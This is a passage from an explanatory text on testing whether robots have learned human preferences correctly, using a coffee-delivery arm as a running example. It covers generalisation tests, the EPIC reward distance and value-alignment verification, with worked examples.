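People have to judge the qualities that nobody has written as rules. A useful test would show them the robot's behaviour without naming the method, then ask whether they would want the robot to behave that way every day. Asking whether the robot acts as they would is less useful, since around half the drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator failed to recognise their own driving. A tester can also count how often people step in, as Schwager and colleagues did.

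Many user studies test whether people can convey a preference that the researchers gave them. In the study of *CRED* (2026), a method that designs environments for preference questions, participants compared pairs of robot trajectories. The assigned preference was to avoid passing over electronics in one task and crossing asphalt roads in the other. Assigning the preference let the researchers measure how closely each learned reward matched the right one. But a good match is not evidence that the participants would have chosen the same behaviour for themselves.

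The person using the robot may also be the wrong person to ask, or at least not the only one. Basu and colleagues, Schwager and colleagues, and Merker and colleagues took their ratings from people riding in, driving or teaching the machine. In the office, suppose an impatient employee gives the direct route 5 out of 5 and the colleague whose laptop lies under it gives it 1. The average is 3, the same as if both found the robot mediocre. A tester should report the two ratings separately, because the colleague bears the risk without benefiting from the delivery.

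### Does it still do so in new situations?

Repeating the demonstrated task cannot distinguish between goals that recommend the same behaviour there. A more informative test has four steps:

1. List the goals, or simpler rules, that fit the demonstrations.
2. Work out what a robot following each one would do in various new situations.
3. Set up situations in which the answers differ.
4. Watch what the robot does, and cross off the explanations that predicted something else.

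Suppose the coffee arm has only two routes, a direct one of length 1.0 and a detour of length 1.5, and has learned to take the detour. The table gives four possible explanations and three tests. In the last test, the tester removes the laptop and puts a box on the direct route, which lengthens it to 2.0.

| What the robot may have learned | Laptop removed | Newspaper in the laptop's place | Laptop removed, box on the direct route |
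|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid laptops, otherwise keep the route short | Direct | Direct | Detour |
| Avoid flat objects, otherwise keep the route short | Direct | Detour | Detour |
| Longer is better | Detour | Detour | Round the box |
| Repeat the recorded path | Detour | Detour | Detour |

A robot that learned "longer is better" from the person's precautions still takes the detour when the laptop is removed, which reveals the error. No two rows match in all three tests, so the tests together distinguish all four explanations.

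A few attempts are usually enough to tell the two preferences apart because the predictions are so different. Suppose a robot that avoids laptops takes the direct route across an empty desk 95% of the time, and a robot that likes long routes does so 5% of the time. Three direct trips in a row would be about 6,900 times as likely from the first robot as from the second. Snyder and colleagues could not distinguish rates of 68% and 76% after 100 attempts each because the rates were so close.

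This procedure also gives a designer something specific to look for when she chooses among policies by inspection, as Abbeel and Ng suggested. But it can only test explanations that somebody has thought of. If the arm had learned to avoid shiny objects rather than laptops, it would still pass all three tests, and would then take needless detours round a steel lunchbox.

A policy trained by behaviour cloning may not have a goal. If it takes the detour across an empty desk, the reason may be that no recording contained an empty desk. The test has still found a fault, but the designer should be careful about using it to predict what the robot will do elsewhere. It helps to change one thing at a time. *MANIGUARD* varies a single aspect of the scene while keeping the task and the safety rule the same, so a fall in the safe-success rate points to that change as the cause.

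### Measuring the distance between rewards

When a learning method produces a reward function, researchers can examine it directly as well as watching the robot. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why behaviour can be misleading. Suppose a user likes place A best, then B, then C, but the robot has learned to rank them A, C, B. It will go to A in every test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the place she likes least. A robot with the right reward function may also behave badly because its training failed.

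Their measure, EPIC, gives the distance between two reward functions without training a robot on either. It first removes potential shaping, such as the 5 points the arm gained for entering the space above the laptop and lost for leaving it. To do this, it replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$ in situation $s$, and $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two situations and an action drawn at random. Any potential added to the reward cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves, which removes differences of scale. The distance is

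$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In one example, two rewards on a small grid lead to the same best route when every move works as intended, so watching the robot would suggest that they are equivalent. But the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the floor is slippery, because under one of the rewards the robot then does better to accept a penalty of 1 to keep away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

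Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward, even in a new environment. If $R$ is the right reward, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards, and $K$, which is at least 1, grows if the chosen collection of moves underrepresents those the robot will make. The limit is loose. If every reward is $+1$ or $-1$ and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200 points, but a distance of 0.27 gives a limit of 432 even when $K$ is 1. The distance would have to be below 0.125 for the limit to rule out any possible loss.

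The choice of moves used to compare rewards can also hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that was correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the right reward was only 0.00005 when measured on an expert's moves, because the expert never went near the spot, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves. In the coffee task, comparing rewards only on the person's detours would show no difference between one that penalises crossing the laptop and one with no such penalty.

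The maze experiments also showed that a robot can behave well even when it has learned a bad reward. An adversarial inverse reinforcement learning method trained a policy and a reward together. That policy scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the right reward. But when the researchers trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, it scored −27.3 in the same maze, because the reward was adequate only for the moves the original policy made.

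EPIC's main practical limitation is that it needs the correct reward function to compare against. Benchmark designers have one, but nobody has a formula for what the woman at the desk wants. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a substitute from a large amount of human data, but the substitute may contain errors too. EPIC also can't assess a cloned policy, which has no reward function to measure.

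### A driving test for values

A human driving examiner doesn't measure everything a candidate wants. She sets a few situations chosen to reveal dangerous drivers. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for an equivalent test for robots. They count a robot's policy $\pi$ as aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if, by the person's own reward $R$, it does almost as well as possible from every situation $s$:

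$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon .$$

$V_R^*(s)$ is the best total anyone could expect from that situation, and $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is what the robot can expect.

Their strongest results assume that the robot always acts to maximise some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. The tester can then ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. Each answer rules out some sets of weights the robot could have, and a few well-chosen questions may rule out every harmful set.

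In the coffee task, let $w_L$ be the robot's weight on length and $w_P$ its weight on passing over the laptop. The available routes are the direct one (length 1.0), the detour (1.5) and the long way round the desk (3.0). Two questions are enough:

- Is the detour better than the direct route? A yes means that $1.5w_L>1.0w_L+w_P$, or $w_P<0.5w_L$.
- Is the detour better than the long route? A yes means that $1.5w_L>3.0w_L$, so $w_L$ is negative.

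A robot that prefers only short routes fails the first question, and one that prefers longer routes passes the first but fails the second. Any robot that answers yes to both will take the detour at this desk. Its penalty may still be wrong for another desk, since a robot with a penalty of 20 passes even if the person's penalty is 2.

Brown and colleagues proved that two test environments are enough to verify a robot's alignment in every environment with the same situations and reward, but only for a tester with the extraordinary ability to construct any environment and learn the robot's entire policy in it. Verification takes fewer environments than learning an unknown reward, because the tester only has to check the robot against a reward she already knows.

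Real testers usually have to watch the robot act, which is weaker evidence. A robot that sometimes chooses at random may take the right action during the test and the wrong one later, so no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which situations to observe. One method picked situations where the best action is much better than the average one, such as the moment before the cup reaches the laptop, but many of the situations it picked often tested the same thing.

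They also built tests for people who can't write down their reward. They ask the person to compare trajectories, then turn the answers into questions for the robot. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, one test classified every robot correctly with six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the test was 72% accurate.

A few answers can stand for all of the robot's behaviour because the test assumes that the robot maximises a reward. A cloned policy could give six right answers and then a wrong one. The assumption of shared features is also demanding, though Brown and colleagues argue that an approximate match may still give a useful test, and that a robot can ask for help when it detects a missing feature. Even a perfect test checks the robot only against the preferences of the person it was based on, so a robot that carries the impatient employee's coffee over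 a colleague's laptop will pass a test based on that employee's preferences.
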